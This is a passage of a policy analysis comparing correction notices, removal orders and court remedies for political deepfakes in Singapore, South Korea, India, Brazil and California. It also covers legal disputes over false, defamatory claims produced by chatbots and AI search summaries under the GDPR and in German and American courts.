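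| Hours after posting | Views still to come, all of which a removal prevents | Views prevented, or their equivalent, by a correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 841,000 | 572,000 |
| 12 | 500,000 | 340,000 |
| 24 | 250,000 | 170,000 |
| 48 | 62,500 | 42,500 |
| 66 | 22,000 | 15,000 |

The 68% is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on the curve. If r is the share of later views that a correction prevents and w is the share of the video's influence that it removes for everyone else, the correction is worth

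r + (1 − r) × w

of a removal made at the same time. Here that is 0.135 + 0.865 × 0.63, or 0.68. The weakest number is w. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants had to read the warning before they watched, whereas many people will overlook a small notice under a post. If w were 0.3, the correction would be worth only 39% of a removal. If the notice worked as well as the most successful fact-checks in Dan's experiment, it would be worth nearly as much as a removal.

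Speed can matter more than the choice of remedy. With w at 0.63, a correction after 17 hours does as much good as a removal after 24. By about 66 hours, the average delay for a Community Note, neither remedy can do much. After 6.25 days, the average for Singapore's orders up to June 2024, fewer than 200 of the million views would still be to come. Real posts keep drawing views for longer than this curve assumes, and some revive when a well-known account shares them, so the late figures understate how much good either remedy can do.

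The calculation so far leaves out the 750,000 people who saw the clip on the first day. Deleting it doesn't help them unless somebody also tells them it was fake. A correction can reach them if the platform notifies earlier viewers, which Singapore's law lets a minister require of large platforms. Removal's advantage in the example is 80,000 views. A correction offsets this if the later notice reduces the clip's influence on earlier viewers by 11% on average, for example by reaching a third of them and removing a third of the influence on each. That seems achievable for a bank rumour, which a viewer can check, and less so for a damaging clip of a politician. The benefit would also fade within weeks, though for a bank run a few days may be all that matters. A government could also order both a removal and a notice to earlier viewers.

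### Copies and publicity

Deleting a post usually removes its reposts too, but leaves any copies that people have uploaded separately. In the example, removal loses its advantage if it leads 80,000 of the 250,000 later viewers, about a third, to watch an unlabelled copy elsewhere. People who find a clip missing have a reason to search for a copy. Automatic blocking misses altered copies, so the share of people who find one will depend on how determined the uploaders are.

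A correction notice on one post doesn't carry over to new uploads of the same falsehood, and it won't deter people who spread the falsehood on purpose, but it may slow copying by others. Reposts fall after a post receives a Community Note, which suggests that many people lose interest in spreading a post once they see that others dispute it. Some of them might otherwise have uploaded it again.

News of a removal can also draw people to the post, which is known as the Streisand effect. This matters most for obscure posts. If a clip would have had 4,000 views, removing it after 24 hours prevents 1,000 of them on the same curve, and a news story that sends 1,000 people to a copy cancels the benefit. The same story would make almost no difference for the clip with a million views.

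Corrections also attract publicity, as two of Teo's interviewees in Singapore found. But people who hear about a correction and look up the original post see the official reply beside it, while those who look for a removed post find either nothing or a copy without the reply.

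## How authorities have handled political deepfakes

In late 2025, Chinese-language videos predicting the downfall of Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, began to appear on YouTube. The broadcaster CNA spent three weeks analysing nearly 300 of them, from more than 30 channels, according to *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos*, the South China Morning Post's republication of its findings. The videos had synthetic Mandarin voiceovers and subtitles in traditional characters, although Singapore uses simplified ones. Seven in ten attacked Wong, and the same channels also carried videos about other world leaders.

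Some videos claimed that Lee Hsien Loong was about to remove Wong, his successor, Malay Mail reported. Others predicted that competition from a Chinese port would cause economic collapse, although Singapore's port had handled a record 44.66 million containers in 2025. The uploaders added hashtags naming Singapore and Wong, so people searching YouTube in Chinese for news about either were likely to come across the videos. The videos drew millions of views, though experts told CNA that some of the views may have come from bots.

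RSIS (2026) described an assembly line in which generative AI writes the script, reads it aloud and edits the video, for as little as US$1 to US$2 per 20-minute video. At that price, all 300 videos would have cost US$300 to US$600.

### Why no minister issued a correction

On 2 March 2026, Singapore's digital ministry listed for parliament several laws the government could use (MDDI, 2026). Ministers can correct AI-generated falsehoods under POFMA. The media regulator can order platforms to block "egregious" content under the Broadcasting Act, and a law on foreign interference lets the government keep out material that is part of a hostile information campaign.

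Three days later, Fadli Fawzi, an opposition member of parliament, asked why no minister had issued a correction direction over a video of 17 January, which called Wong's resignation "a foregone conclusion". MDDI (2026) replied that people living in Singapore would clearly see that the videos had "entirely made-up storylines". It added that CNA and the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao had already reported the government's statement on them. It also said that YouTube had found that most of the videos and accounts the ministry knew of broke its rules on misinformation and spam, and had removed them. The ministry did not mention any order under the other laws either.

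The claim that nobody would be fooled is the weakest of these reasons. POFMA does not require a minister to show that people believed a statement, and ministers have corrected rumours that many readers doubted. The Telegram users whom Ng and Loke studied in 2020 were mostly sceptical of the COVID-19 claims that the government had corrected.

Sylvia Lim, another opposition member, asked whether the government tested such videos on vulnerable groups before deciding that they were too obviously fake to need a direction. She also asked how much public confusion would lead it to act. MDDI (2026) answered in May that the usual two conditions for a Correction Direction apply to deepfakes. The government can instead use the Online Criminal Harms Act to have a deepfake blocked if it reasonably suspects that the deepfake furthers a crime listed in the Act. The threshold is lower for scams and malicious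 cyber activity. The ministry said it weighed a range of factors and that no single one was decisive. It described no tests and did not say how much confusion would lead it to act, but it accepted that some people are less able to tell fact from falsehood online and pointed to classes for them.

The government's press statement partly served as a correction. But it reached people who follow the news in Singapore, who were the least likely to be fooled, and viewers who found the videos through a search would not have seen it.

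YouTube's removals are the best of the three reasons for not issuing POFMA directions. Google terminated several accounts within 12 hours of being told about them, according to The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong*. Anonymous uploaders could have ignored a Correction Direction. YouTube would have had to obey a Targeted Correction Direction, but its duty to label identical copies would not have covered a video with a new script. The government would have been adding notices to individual videos while the channels kept making more.

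Removal didn't stop the videos either, because replacement channels appeared quickly. The ministry acknowledged that similar videos and accounts had resurfaced. Lianhe Zaobao had interviewed Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, for its February report on the videos. According to NUS Computing's *Fabricating Political Upheaval in Singapore*, he suggested using AI to filter them, as email services filter spam. He also warned that some of the videos might be a cover for selling products deceptively.

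The Online Citizen thought the decision contradicted the government's case for POFMA. In 2019 ministers had told parliament that the law was mainly for large platforms, bots, fake accounts and foreign operations, yet they had used it mostly against politicians, independent media and activists. The site overstates this by calling these groups the "overwhelming majority" of cases, since COVID-19 was the largest topic in the dataset Goh analysed. But its comparison is fair. Ministers issued no corrections between mid-November 2025 and mid-March 2026, while the Wong videos were circulating. Later in March, they corrected The Online Citizen for its inferences about two soldiers, and a website with a named editor is a much easier target than 30 disposable channels.

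The government refused to use its powers and left the matter to YouTube, which deleted whole channels. This also left less speech online than a correction would have. Unlike Correction Directions, YouTube's deletions do not appear in a public register or carry a right of appeal to a court. Anyone whose channel was closed by mistake would have had to rely on the company's own appeal process, though the videos may not have deserved more protection than that.

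The same approach became harder to sustain over the summer. In July, CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) reported about 500 videos making false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, with more than three million views in total. Two weeks later, CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) described videos that used the face of Ma, founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, and mixed praise of Singapore with falsehoods. These had more than a million views in total. The averages were roughly 6,000 views per TikTok video and 4,000 per Ma video. An official notice on a video with so few views could easily bring it more viewers than it already had.

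### The posts that Singapore did block

In June 2026 Singapore's police used the Online Criminal Harms Act to order YouTube, Facebook and X to block 14 posts in the country. The posts, mostly in Chinese, claimed that Indians were overrunning Singapore. AsiaOne's *Videos targeting Indian community 'undermine the very basis of our society'* (2026) quoted Edwin Tong, the second minister for home affairs, as saying that foreign internet users had probably produced them independently and that there was no evidence of a campaign by another government. When journalists asked whether blocking the posts would draw attention to them, Tong answered that the government had to act anyway because the posts could divide Singaporeans.

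The posts used real pictures of crowds in Little India, probably taken on migrant workers' days off, and of Indian worshippers at a religious festival. In parliament that July, a minister of state called the claims false, but also gave the attack on a multiracial society and the foreign source as reasons to act firmly (Hamzah, 2026, *More fake, AI content entering S’pore’s online space*). He added that more fake and AI-generated content was entering Singapore's online space.

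Singapore blocked genuine footage with inflammatory captions but announced no action of its own against hundreds of AI fabrications about its prime minister. Its choice of remedy depended much more on the likely harm than on whether AI was used. The government may also have preferred blocking because some of the claims were hard to correct, such as one post's opinion that Singapore's multiracial policy was a "facade". The police power applies to posts that further a listed crime, whether they are true, false or neither. This makes it useful against incitement but riskier in the hands of a government that defines incitement broadly.

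### Removal for deepfakes of candidates

Singapore does have one rule that makes removal the normal response to a deepfake. In October 2024, with support from every party in parliament, it amended its election laws to ban certain fakes of candidates. Josephine Teo (2024), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, set out four tests, all of which the material must meet:

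1. It is online election advertising, meaning it could reasonably be seen as intended to help or harm a candidate or party.
2. Somebody generated or altered it digitally, with AI or with older tools such as Photoshop.
3. It shows a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do.
4. It is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it.

The ban applies from the issue of the election writ until polls close. It covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones. Reposting a fake is also an offence, though people who had no reason to know it was fake have a defence. The ban does not cover cartoons, beauty filters, unrealistic memes or private chats, though it does apply to large chat groups that anyone can join.

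The returning officer, who runs the election, enforces the ban by issuing a "corrective direction". Despite its name, this is a removal order, which requires the publisher to take the material down or the platform to block it in Singapore. A platform that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to S$1,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

| | Correction Direction under POFMA | Corrective direction against a candidate deepfake |
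|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A minister, or a senior civil servant during an election | The returning officer |
| What is false | Any statement of fact | What the candidate appears to say or do |
| When it is available | At any time | From the writ to the close of polling |
| What happens to the post | It stays up with a notice | It comes down or is blocked in Singapore |
| Further challenge | Appeal to the High Court, which rehears the case | Judicial review |

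POFMA already allowed removal, as Josephine Teo told parliament, so the government did not need a new law just to take deepfakes down. MDDI's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024) said only that the existing law dealt with "individual pieces of online falsehoods against the public interest" and that elections needed a more targeted law. The new law takes the decision away from ministers and their civil servants and replaces the broad public interest test with a narrower one, whether the person said or did what the content shows. It also makes publishing such a fake an offence in itself.

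In *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, Teo (2024) argued for removal mainly on the grounds that people tend to doubt gossip but are more likely to accept a realistic video of a candidate as fact. She compared an AI-made podcast about a candidate's past to "coffeeshop talk". She said labelled fakes would not be exempt because some viewers miss labels and others strip them off before reposting. She also thought it unacceptable for even a small group to vote on the basis of a false recording.

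Experiments on deepfake warnings support this reasoning. In one, nearly half of the viewers who were warned still relied on the fake. The support is strongest for the last few days of a campaign, when there is little time for the damage to fade or for a candidate to reply. A fake posted at the start of a longer campaign would leave more time for a correction.

The comparison with gossip also helps to explain the government's restraint over Wong. According to CNA, the videos mostly had a narrator telling stories about him, which is close to the podcast in Teo's example, so the ban might not have covered them even during an election. It would not have covered the fakes of Ma, who was not a candidate. Members of parliament had asked about deepfakes of people who were not candidates, such as a celebrity shown endorsing one. Teo replied that the law could not easily distinguish people who are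 influential enough from those who are not.

### When the recording is genuine

A politician can call a real recording fake, a problem Singapore's parliament discussed as the "liar's dividend". This is more dangerous under the election law than under a correction law, because a false claim could take the recording offline. Candidates who ask for a removal must therefore declare that the material misrepresents them. If they knowingly lie, they face a fine of up to S$2,000 and a ban from standing for election, and can lose the seat they won. Officials also run their own technical tests on the material.

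These penalties are heavy but may not always deter a false declaration. In a hypothetical race, a genuine recording cuts a candidate's chance of winning from 60% to 20%, and a false declaration would restore the 60%. If there is a 50% chance that the authorities will later prove the lie and take the seat away, the candidate still has a 30% chance of winning and keeping it. Leaving aside the fine, the ban and the disgrace, lying improves the candidate's odds unless the chance of exposure is at least two in three. The detection tools therefore matter more than the penalty. The government declined to disclose the tools' full capabilities so that forgers could not learn to evade them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how often the tools are wrong.

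Publishers who think an order is mistaken can send evidence to the returning officer and then apply for judicial review. Judges then usually ask whether the official acted lawfully and reasonably, without deciding the facts afresh. Under POFMA, the High Court does decide for itself whether a statement is false, so Singapore's harsher remedy has weaker court review. Even a quick hearing could come too late, since the government expects people and platforms to obey within hours and the 2025 campaign lasted nine days.

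The returning officer is not formally independent of politics either. The prime minister appoints the officer (Chelvan and Chan, 2025, *Law banning deepfakes of candidates in place for first time in GE2025*) and is usually a candidate too. The tests are the same for every candidate, and the government promised to tell the public about each order. Publishing the orders would let people count how many helped the governing party, but not how many opposition requests the officer refused.

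The law lets authorised news organisations show a banned fake in their reports. He Ting Ru, an opposition member, opposed the exemption, and Teo replied that the public needs to see fakes to learn how realistic they are. That is a good argument for a wider exemption, since an independent fact-checker without authorisation, or an ordinary voter who reposts a clip to debunk it, could still break the law.

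### The 2025 election

Singapore's first election under the ban was on 3 May 2025. CNA found 11 potentially problematic AI videos beforehand, seven of them featuring Wong, according to The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025). The most popular, with more than 70,000 plays on TikTok, combined an AI-made portrait of Wong with a synthetic voice speaking Thai. It was captioned with the true news that parliament had dissolved. Few voters in Singapore would have mistaken the video for a speech by Wong, so it probably failed the realism test.

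According to Marketing-Interactive's *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister*, Josephine Teo said afterwards that Singapore had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes and that most AI-generated content in the campaign was light-hearted. The law may have deterred people from making fakes, or nobody may have planned many, and one election isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

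The government did order removals during the campaign, but on the grounds that foreigners had published the posts. On 25 April, the home affairs ministry and the elections department jointly announced corrective directions requiring Meta to block several Facebook posts (MHA, 2025). Singapore's election law forbids foreigners to publish election advertising, whether or not it is accurate, so the orders did not require a finding that the posts were false.

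More than 20 fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram also spread misleading claims about parties and candidates. Many reportedly used AI-generated pictures to pass as Singaporeans. The ban on deepfakes doesn't cover this tactic because the pictures showed the accounts' supposed owners, not the candidates. MDDI said at the time that it was monitoring the accounts for foreign interference.

CIVICUS (2025), a global alliance of civil society groups, described Singapore's deepfake rules as among the most advanced in the world, but warned that the state's control over public debate can blur the line between regulating disinformation and censorship. The candidate rule is so far weak evidence of that problem, because it is narrow and the known orders of 2025 concerned other matters. A closely fought election would be a better test of the rule.

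### Deletion requests in South Korea and Malaysia

South Korea's ban is broader. Since January 2024, its election law has prohibited campaign videos containing AI-generated content in the 90 days before an election. Violators face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (almost S$50,000). Singapore considered a temporary ban on all political deepfakes but rejected it because some uses of AI, such as improving a campaign video's background, deceive nobody. A broad ban reduces the need for election officials to judge what is false, but it also deprives honest campaigns of a cheap tool.

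The National Election Commission looks for banned material and asks platforms to delete it. Jung Heeyong, a member of parliament, obtained the commission's figures for the two elections of 2022, the 2024 general election and the 2025 presidential election. The Asia Business Daily published them in *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*.

| Type of violation | Posts detected | Share of the 251,379 total |
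|---|---|---|
| Breaking rules on publishing opinion polls | 176,226 | 70.1% |
| False information | 33,890 | 13.5% |
| Slander of candidates | 14,044 | 5.6% |
| Deepfake videos | 10,898 | 4.3% |
| Insults based on region or gender | 3,145 | 1.3% |

Deepfakes were a small part of the commission's work but increased quickly. In October 2024, Josephine Teo told Singapore's parliament that the commission had taken down 388 so far. If that count is comparable with the total of 10,898, then about 10,500 came later, mostly around the 2025 presidential election, and that is 27 times the earlier number. Better detection could explain part of the increase. The total may also include clips that no viewer would have believed, since the law does not require that anyone be deceived.

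Platforms had not deleted 11,105 of the 251,379 posts, about 4%. Most of those left up were on Facebook and Instagram. Deletion took an average of 3.5 days on South Korean platforms and 13.6 days on foreign ones. These figures cover every type of violation, so they may not describe deepfakes well, but delays of that length would make removal almost pointless. On the curve assumed earlier, a clip with a million potential views would have fewer than 8,000 of them still to come after 3.5 days, and a Singaporean campaign would be over after 13.6 days.

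Jung, a member of the People Power Party, used the figures to call for stricter supervision of global platforms and described the posts still online as a threat to democracy. But seven in ten of the commission's detections concerned opinion polls, so many of those posts may have contained accurate poll results published without the required details. South Korea's total is therefore a poor measure of how many falsehoods it removes.

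Malaysia's regulator also works through requests. Service providers took down 713 deepfakes involving political party leaders at its request between 1 January 2025 and 15 September 2026, slightly more than one a day, according to Berita Harian's *713 kandungan imej deepfake babit pemimpin parti politik M’sia diturunkan penyedia khidmat* (2026). The total does not show how many depicted government leaders and how many depicted their opponents. Such requests are harder to challenge than orders because the provider can say that it applied its own rules.

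### India's three-hour rule and its satirists

India's election commission uses labels and removal together. In October 2025, during the Bihar state election campaign, it told parties to put a label such as "AI-Generated" on synthetic material, covering 10% of the display area. Parties also had to remove misleading material within three hours of a notice and keep records of their AI-generated material and who made it, according to Deccan Herald's *Contaminating level playing field*. In April 2026, the Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* repeated the labelling rule and gave platforms three hours to act on misleading or unlawful AI content.

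Labeling lets a party use an AI-made image of its own leader at a rally, and the commission doesn't have to decide whether every such image is deceptive. The three-hour limit works less well. A party can check its own post in minutes because it knows what it made, but a platform has to rely on someone else's claim about a stranger's video. Notices sent through the Sahyog portal put platforms under the same time pressure.

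Satire is most at risk when there is no time to check complaints. A comedian who clones a minister's voice for a joke has made something literally false, and someone who sees only the complaint may not realise it is a joke. Meta does not report how many AI-made depictions of public figures it has restricted in India, so the public cannot tell how many were jokes or attempts to deceive.

In July 2026, the Delhi High Court considered a request from Raghav Chadha, a member of India's upper house, for protection from deepfake videos, altered pictures and other synthetic media that he said aimed to damage his image. According to SCC Online's *Political Satire, a Dog Dressed as Lord Krishna, and 40+ More Stories* (2026), the court held that public figures must accept satire as an unpleasant but inevitable part of the job. It added that AI-generated content may justify intervention if it is profane,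 vulgar or malicious, or seriously harms a person's dignity. The court granted only part of Chadha's request.

Court review protects ordinary satire better than a police notice does, because a judge has to look at the material. But the Delhi court's test depends partly on how offensive a fake is, whereas Singapore's depends on whether people would believe it, which is a better standard for a law about falsehoods. Singapore's election law would not cover a crude AI cartoon of a politician crawling out of a sewer, because nobody would believe it, but a Delhi judge might find that it harms the politician's dignity.

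Chadha sued "Ashok Kumar", the name Indian lawyers use for defendants they cannot identify. Anonymous satirists are unlikely to come to court to explain their work, so the judge may hear mainly from the person who was offended.

### Judges and the right of reply in Brazil

In February 2024, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate. A candidate who uses one can lose the right to stand or, if elected, lose the office. The court's campaign rules also require campaigns to label other material made with AI. Platforms can be liable if they do not promptly remove specified kinds of dangerous content during the campaign, which gives them a reason to delete anything doubtful.

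Brazilian election law also contains a much older remedy, the right of reply, which resembles a court-ordered correction. A candidate or party can apply for a reply to a defamatory statement or a claim known to be false. The accused has 24 hours to respond, and the judge should rule within 72 hours of the application. If the applicant wins, the reply must appear in the same place and with the same prominence as the original, and stay online for at least twice as long. Whoever was responsible for the original must pay for the reply.

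If a false post had been up for five days, for example, the reply would have to stay up for at least ten. This helps because corrections often get less exposure than the claims they answer. The reply comes from the person the falsehood was about, and a judge rather than a minister decides whether it should appear. This would make it harder for a government to use the remedy to protect its own version of events, though a candidate who belongs to the government can apply like anyone else.

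The right-of-reply procedure is fast by court standards but slow compared with how quickly a video can spread. A candidate who complained on a Monday morning could wait until Thursday for a ruling, and the reply might go up a day or two later. A court can order removal sooner. The right of reply also requires a defendant, so it works well against a rival campaign but badly against a throwaway account.

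### California's two laws

California tried to regulate platforms and publishers separately, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024. The first, the Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act, required large platforms to block materially deceptive deepfakes of candidates from 120 days before an election until election day, as Josephine Teo told Singapore's parliament. Platforms had to act within 72 hours of a valid report and label some other deceptive election content. The second law let candidates, election officials and recipients of deceptive election material sue people who distributed it with malice. Parody was lawful only if it carried a disclaimer.

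Christopher Kohls had made a parody campaign advertisement in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her own candidacy. He sued to challenge the laws on the day Newsom signed them, and the social network X, the video site Rumble and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later sued as well. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez, of the federal court in Sacramento, blocked most of the publishers' law while the case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, continued. In August 2025 he struck down both laws.

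Mendez ruled against the platform law under Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which prevents states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. He therefore didn't need to decide whether the law violated freedom of speech. His ruling covered the duty to label as well as the duty to remove, so Section 230 would probably also block a state that tried to copy Singapore's Targeted Correction Directions. It would not block Congress, which can make exceptions to its own law and has already imposed one removal duty on platforms, in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

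The publishers' law failed under the First Amendment, which protects a good deal of false speech, particularly about politics. Mendez accepted that California had a strong interest in protecting elections from fake recordings of candidates. But the law also covered jokes, exaggeration and criticism, and the state had less restrictive options, such as answering false speech with more speech. People might also have avoided making lawful parodies for fear that any offended recipient could sue.

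The law failed in court despite its disclaimer provision. The disclaimer had to be as large as the biggest text in the video, and Kohls argued that it would fill the screen in his video and ruin the joke. American judges treat an order to add words to one's own speech as a restriction that the state must justify. Singapore's Court of Appeal had reached the opposite conclusion about Correction Directions in 2021. The amount of content covered may explain some of the disagreement, since a notice above an article leaves the article readable, while a label that covers a 30-second parody comes close to removing it.

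## False statements made by chatbots and AI search summaries

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, of Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, although The Decoder noted that the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

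OpenAI's system generated this false story when Holmen typed his question, and he may have been its only reader. In the cases described so far, by contrast, somebody posted the falsehood, if only from a throwaway account.

### No fixed text

A chatbot's language model writes each answer a few letters at a time instead of looking up a stored statement about a person. It picks each piece partly at random from the likely continuations, so the same question can produce different answers. Search summaries and many chatbots also feed web pages into the model first, and their answers change when the pages do. Corrections and removals therefore have no fixed post to act on, and deleting one answer has no effect on the next.

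The randomness also makes complaints hard to check. Suppose a falsehood appears in 2% of the answers to a certain question. An official who asks the question 20 times has a chance of

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

of seeing it, and so will fail to confirm a true complaint two times out of three. The same difficulty comes back after a repair. If 300 test questions produce no false answer, the official can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1%, and only for that wording of the question. If 10,000 people then ask it in a year, nearly 100 of them could still get the falsehood.

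The company can do better by searching its own logs for the false claim, which would also show how many people received it, but this means searching users' private conversations for a named person.

### What a company can change

The most thorough repair is to change the model itself. A company can retrain it without the text that contained the falsehood, but this works only if such a text existed. Nobody has explained where the false story about Holmen came from, and the model may have generated it from ordinary material about other people. The company can instead train the model further on correct answers. This makes the falsehood less likely to appear, but nobody can inspect the model's billions of parameters to confirm that a claim is gone, and it may return in the next version. If a company has published its model for download, it can't change the copies that other people run.

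It is easier to give the model better information when a question comes in. ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI let it search the web, according to Dawn (2025). Searching helps if accurate pages about the person exist and the system uses them. But a search can also pull in pages about somebody else, and the old answer may return if the search doesn't run.

Blocking a name or topic is the most dependable way to stop a chatbot from answering a direct question, but it also blocks every true answer, including those about other people with the same name. A filter is narrower because it withholds only finished answers that contain a forbidden claim. However, it has to catch "served time for fraud" as well as "convicted of fraud", in every language the chatbot writes. A strict filter might also withhold an accurate sentence reporting that a chatbot had falsely accused someone.

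Companies already display a general notice that their chatbots can make mistakes. Joakim Söderberg, a lawyer at the Austrian privacy group noyb, told reporters that this "tiny" disclaimer "clearly isn't enough". Clark and Lewandowsky's results with general deepfake warnings support his view. A notice about a specific claim should work better, but a company can add one only if it knows about the claim.

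None of these measures helps people who have already read the false answer. The company has to contact them to correct it, which it can do if they were logged in and it kept the conversation. It cannot reach people who heard the claim from those readers.

### Rectification and erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires personal data to be accurate (Article 5). People can have inaccurate data about them corrected (Article 16) and can have their data erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing (Article 17). The right to erasure has an exception for freedom of expression and information. A company that corrects or erases data must tell each recipient of that data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort (Article 19). A user who received a false answer is arguably such a recipient.

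The rights to correction and erasure suit different people. A politician whose birthday a chatbot gets wrong wants it to give the right date, while Holmen, a private person, might be content if it gave no answer about him. Blocking his name would have roughly the same effect for him as erasure, but blocking the politician's name would not correct the date. Blocking also leaves the underlying model unchanged.

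This difference was at issue in noyb's first complaint against OpenAI. In April 2024, the group complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT had given the wrong birthday for noyb's founder (IAPP, 2024). OpenAI answered that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. If that is right, the company can offer only something like erasure to a person who asks for rectification.

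noyb filed the second complaint, Holmen's, with Norway's authority on 20 March 2025. The group argued in *Complaint* (2025) that processing leading to inaccurate outputs breaches the accuracy rule in Article 5. OpenAI said it was still reviewing the case and looking for ways to make its models more accurate. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision by early December 2026, 31 months after the first and 20 after the second.

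The hard question in Holmen's case is whether the data includes what is stored in the model or only the answers it gives. noyb says the false information is still in the system, even though ChatGPT no longer produces it. If the authority agrees that this breaches the law, OpenAI might have to retrain its model for one person, with no way of proving that the retraining had worked. Almost any model that has ever invented a fact about somebody would also be unlawful, and Holmen would be no safer from hearing the story again. Counting only the answers is more practical, provided the company remains responsible when the false answer comes back, and on that view web search has already fixed most of the problem.

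### The Munich injunction

Two publishers that took Google to court in Munich couldn't use these rights, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. They relied instead on a German right that protects a business's reputation.

According to Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), a search on 20 January 2026 for the name Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word. Six days later, the search produced a different text with overlapping accusations, including one about bills for telephone calls that never took place. One cited source, a law firm's warning about another company, did not mention the publishers.

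The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. On 10 February a search still brought up similar accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point the overview changed again and began warning users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, and Google argued that there was nothing left to forbid.

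On 28 May the court ordered Google not to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts normally hold a search engine liable only if it ignores a report of an obvious violation, since it cannot check the whole web. The Munich judges refused to extend this protection to the overviews because Google's system had written them in its own words and structure, and they contained accusations that were in none of the linked pages. Google could check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone. If Google were not liable, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because no other website had made these claims.

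Google also argued that users could follow the links and see for themselves. The court answered that a summary would lose most of its usefulness if readers had to check every link.

The order prohibits the claims themselves, regardless of web address or search query, so it works even though there is no post to delete. Because the text changes, Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the accusations again. It had also not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty, so the court found that the risk of repetition remained. Unlike an ordinary takedown, which ends when the platform deletes the post, the order requires Google to keep these claims out of its overviews indefinitely.

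The injunction came 115 days after the publishers' first letter. It does not help people who read the January texts, and the publishers had not asked for a correction.

The order also gives Google a reason to remove too much. The easiest way to comply with many orders like this one would be to show no overview whenever someone searches for a company's name with the word "scam", and users would lose accurate warnings too. The court gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because an algorithm had generated the opinions in the overview and they expressed nobody's convictions. That is a fair view of Google's interest, but users also have an interest in learning about real frauds.

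The judges examined the accusations one by one. For the damaging ones, Google had to show that they were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. For a milder claim, that the publishers worked with a debt collector, the publishers had to show that it was false. They did not, so Google may repeat it. The court rejected another request, about dubious subscription sales, saying that neither overview had made that statement. Yet the first overview, which Munich Regional Court I (2026) reproduced in the official German text, ends with a warning in almost those words. If judges can miss a sentence in a half-page summary, a filter that has to find every rewording of it will also make mistakes.

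The German broadcaster DW reported that the ruling was not final and that Google said it would appeal. No appeal decision appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### Other courts

A Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion within days, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). A perfume company had complained that Google's AI answers listed its brands beside websites selling cheaper imitations. The Decoder reported that the judges called these answers a "new search result format" and said Google had no decisive influence over their content.

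The two cases also differ in their facts. The Berlin case concerned trademarks, and the answers repeated information already on other sites, whereas the Munich overviews added accusations that appeared on none of them. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, reads both rulings as depending on whether the output counts as the provider's own statement. Courts could reconcile them by making a company liable for what its summary adds and treating the rest like search results. This would be a sensible rule, but when a summary accurately repeated someone else's lie, the victim would have to pursue the publisher of the original page, where the ordinary remedies would at least be available.

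Those remedies fit an earlier German case more easily. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly through its own account on X. It had falsely claimed that Campact, a German campaigning association, received taxpayers' money, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*. On 23 September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court prohibited xAI from spreading the claim through that account, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells's *Campact v. XAI*. Anyone could have linked to Grok's reply, and X could have deleted it or put a notice beneath it. According to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), the operator's liability depends on whether the false statement is publicly accessible. By that test, an operator might not be liable for the private answer Holmen received.

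American courts face the same question. Robby Starbuck, a social media activist, sued Google in October 2025 over chatbot answers that had invented criminal records and court documents about him. Digital Watch's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit* lists Google's defences, including that the chatbot had not legally published anything, that no identifiable audience had relied on the answers, and that Google had warned users about errors. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), decided on 24 July, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case, which only allows it to continue. Claims Journal (2026) reported that she left the new questions about AI open, including Starbuck's allegation, which he said he had learned from the chatbot, that Google had deliberately built bias against him into its model.

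Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. The company says customers cancelled contracts after an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices. It is seeking more than $100 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to state court. A correction or removal would not bring those customers back, so damages may matter more to a business that has already lost money.

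### A councillor and an invented conviction

In this invented example, Jutta Brandl sits on a German town council. Three weeks before a local election, a voter shows her a chatbot's answer falsely stating that a court convicted her of embezzlement in 2019. Over the past month, 400 people have asked the chatbot about her, and 20 of the answers (5%) contained the claim. Another 300 people will ask before the vote, and at that rate 15 of them will read the claim unless the chatbot is corrected.

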